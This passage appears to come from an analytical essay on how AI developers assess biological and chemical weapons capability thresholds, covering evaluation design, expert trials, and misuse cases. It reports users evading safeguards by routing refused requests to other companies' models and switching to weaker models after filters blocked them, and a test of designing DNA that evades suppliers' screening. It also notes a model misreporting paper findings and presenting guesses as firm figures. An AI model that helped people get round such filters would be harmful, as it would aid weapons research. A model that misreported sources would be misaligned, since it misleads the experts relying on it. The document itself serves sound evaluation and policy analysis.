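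None of the CB-1 tests distinguishes recall from recombination. The planning tasks concern known viruses, so a model could score well by assembling published steps. This is a minor flaw for CB-1, because a recited answer can help a beginner as much as one the model worked out itself.

The scoring is a bigger problem. Mythos 5 scored just under 0.80 on a planning task that older Claude models had passed, largely because its shorter answers left out small steps that earn points. In the DNA test, a model must design fragments that suppliers' safety screening wouldn't catch. Anthropic plans to drop this test because the automatic grading can reject designs that might work and pass others that wouldn't.

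Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied the two automated tests for CB-2. In the RNA test, the model receives sequences with measured scores but isn't told what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score higher. Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Dyno has never published the sequences, so a model can't succeed by remembering the answers.

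A result can be new to the model without being an invention. Dyno chose the problem and the measure of success in advance, so a model that does well is more like an engineer who finds a better coating for the plate of an existing copier than like Carlson, who invented the copier. Anthropic calls both of Dyno's tests necessary but insufficient as early signs of the ability to design new biology.

A model can also be good at predicting but bad at designing. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, beat Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA prediction test but struggled to turn its predictions into new sequences.

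### Generalists against specialists

The strongest sign of CB-2 abilities in Mythos 5 came from the crop-disease exercise. Six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models, and the teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant diseases and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

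The exercise had only six teams, so luck could explain the result. Three generalist and three specialist teams can finish in 20 different orders, counting only which kind of team finishes in which place. In four of these, at least two generalist teams finish ahead of every specialist team. If the two kinds of team were equally good, such a result would therefore occur 20% of the time. The exercise also can't rule out a modest advantage for specialists. Every team had the model, so nobody knows how far apart the two groups would have been without it.

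Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, partly because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed. The graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and a generalist team got the highest score for innovation. Seven of the nine participants who were asked thought they couldn't have finished the task without the model. Together, the two exercises are decent evidence that the gap between specialists and generalists is small when everyone has a model, at least for written plans.

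Only one of the Mythos 5 exercises with people, a chemistry trial, had a control group. Seven chemists used the model and three used just the internet. The model helped, but the trial was too small to measure by how much.

Anthropic also had experts develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. A score of 1 means the model provided a basic synthesis of published work, 3 means it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offered insights that few experts could. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved experts meaningful time. Two chemists rated it comparable to a specialist, and a third chemist gave it 0.

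This scale measures usefulness, which is only loosely related to where an idea came from. An obscure published fact could score a 4, and an original idea that fails could score nothing.

### Why Anthropic stopped short of CB-2

Anthropic's main reason was that Mythos 5 "reliably recombined and extended published knowledge" but rarely came up with anything its reviewers considered new. The model also showed poor judgment. It presented overly optimistic plans and sometimes carried out a plan after detecting a flaw in it. In a trial with five teams planning a biological attack, every plan had critical gaps.

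Mythos 5.1 had much the same weaknesses, and reviewers found two more. It almost never made up a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, an error only someone who knew the field would notice. It also presented guesses as firm figures and proposed plans that ignored the space and staff limits it had been given.

Anthropic said its decision on Mythos 5 was much less clear than those for earlier models, and thought the model might already be able to replace top experts in a few areas. It therefore released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, a restriction well beyond the filters it uses for CB-1.

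A model's weakness at invention is reassuring only if novel weapons require invention. Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis came entirely from combining published facts, and a new weapon might too. In that case, a model that is very good at recombination could help create one even if it can't produce original ideas.

Anthropic also reports that when Mythos 5 went beyond the literature, people needed expertise to pick the promising ideas from the speculation. This would stop a beginner, but the users in CB-2 are expert teams. Suppose one idea in 50 is good and a team asks for 100. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one good idea is:

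1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. The real chance may therefore be much lower, because a hundred attempts that mostly repeat one idea are not much more likely to succeed than a single attempt.

I think poor judgment is a better reason for the verdict, since a model that can't tell when a plan is failing can't replace a specialist who can. But Anthropic couldn't test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it had to rely on experts' opinions about whether they would work. The reviewers also used early versions with safeguards removed. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic suspects that this version had worse judgment than the finished model, so it is slightly less confident in the result.

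Anthropic has since reached the same conclusion about every model it has released, treating Opus 5 in July, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September, and Haiku 5.5 in October as CB-1 but not CB-2. These findings aren't independent, since Sonnet 5.5 passed partly because it is generally less capable than Opus 5.5, which had already passed. Haiku 5.5 had only automated tests.

Outsiders wrote or graded many of the tests, but Anthropic made the final decision. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes that the case against CB-2 depends mostly on exercises with human experts. These exercises are hard for others to repeat, especially when the full results are too dangerous to publish. The review calls for third-party tests and an independent assessment of the risk. That would be an improvement, because the company that decides whether a model has crossed the threshold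 also earns money from releasing it.

### What scientists did with Claude

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The five cases, three involving viruses and two involving toxins, came from a wider report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic withheld the techniques and the names of the institutions and countries.

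*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes two of the cases. In one, somebody asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. A filter blocked the request. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary service that passed refused requests on to other companies' models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the service's operator later regained access.

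In the other case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a study of a dangerous animal virus. Claude helped with planning, data analysis and writing. Filters blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's most capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones.

These cases show that working scientists find even models well below the CB-2 level useful for this kind of research. They don't show how much the models helped or prove that anyone wanted a weapon. Anthropic classed the activity as malicious but acknowledged that such research also has legitimate uses.

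Trials with beginners would miss such users, who may need only faster analysis or a second opinion.

### Is the line between known and novel in the right place?

The best argument for the line is that defences are built around known threats. Vaccines, antidotes, detectors and suppliers' checks may all fail against something new. The Soviet Union began developing the nerve agents later called Novichok in the 1970s, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals didn't include them until its members agreed to add them in 2019, after an attack in England. (The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, but in practice inspectors rely heavily on the lists.)

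Novel weapons also tend to involve different people. A state might want a chatbot's help designing a new weapon, though it doesn't need one to explain an old weapon. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and that new biotechnology could lead to novel threats.

In practice, a filter for known weapons can be fairly narrow, but guarding against unknown ones means restricting large areas of ordinary biology. Anthropic applies these broader restrictions to Opus 5.5 but not to Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, so honest biologists can still use the weaker models freely for most of their work.

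The main objection to calling novel weapons the higher level is that known weapons are bad enough, and the ranking could give the impression that a model at the lower level is fairly safe. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and most people alive today have never had the vaccine. Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, which chemists discovered in 1938, to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

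The line between known and novel weapons is also blurry. The virus cases in Anthropic's disclosure involved changes to agents that scientists already know. If a small change let a known virus escape a vaccine, the virus would be new in the sense that it could evade existing protection, though a specialist might consider the idea obvious. Conversely, a clever new way to produce a known agent would be an invention, but the resulting weapon would still be a known one.

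The novelty of a weapon therefore differs from the novelty of an idea. For weapons, it is more useful to consider whether existing defences would work and how rare the necessary expertise is. Anthropic's current definition of CB-2 already covers expertise. It would be better if it also covered defences, because a modest change that defeats a vaccine could do more harm than a brilliant new design whose effects an existing drug can treat.

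### A verdict on the copier

This example uses all the checks together. Suppose an auditor who can search the whole corpus asks a model for a quicker way to copy office papers. The model describes Carlson's copier, mentions rubbing the plate with a handkerchief, and suggests a timer to switch off the lamp. The results in this table are invented.

| Check | Result | What it supports | Confidence |
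|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and tools | No hints in the prompt, and search was off | The content came from the weights | High |
| Corpus search | The corpus has Carlson's patent, two histories of the copier and a timer manual | The model could have read about every part | High |
| Extraction test | No passage of the patent reaches the 0.1% threshold | The model hasn't memorised the patent's wording | Low |
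| Factual questions | The model names the handkerchief in 18 of 20 attempts | It retains details of Carlson's experiment | High |
| Search for the same words | Only stock phrases match | The output isn't a verbatim copy | High |
| Search for the same meaning | A history describes the same process | The copier is already public | High, but low that this history was the source |
| List of elements | Carlson has five elements and the manual has the sixth | The whole output is a recombination | High |
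| Expert review | Reviewers expect the design to work | The design is sound | High for the copier, moderate for the timer |
| Small model trained without the copier texts | It can't describe the process and never mentions a handkerchief | Models of this size need those texts | Moderate, and low for larger models |
| Trial with beginners | 15 of 50 build a copier with the model, and 10 of 50 without it | The model may help | Low |

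The extraction test suggests that the model retained nothing from the patent, but the factual questions suggest that it retained a detail of the experiment behind it. The auditor shouldn't settle on a conclusion halfway between the two, because the extraction test checks for wording and the questions check for facts. The small model is a useful control, because if it had also suggested a handkerchief, the detail might just have been a good guess.

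The factual questions matter more for access. Both histories also mention the handkerchief, so deleting the patent from the corpus would probably achieve very little.

With only 100 people in the trial, the 95% interval for the success ratio runs from about 0.75 to 3, so the model might have made people anywhere from about 25% less likely to about three times as likely to succeed at building copiers.

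The auditor could reasonably report that the output is a sound recombination of public ideas, that the model retains facts about Carlson's work, and that nobody yet knows how much it helps a beginner. If the copier were a weapon, it would be a known one. A decision on a level like CB-1 would then depend mostly on the trial, which is the weakest evidence in the table. None of the evidence supports a level like CB-2, because no part of the output required a rare expert.
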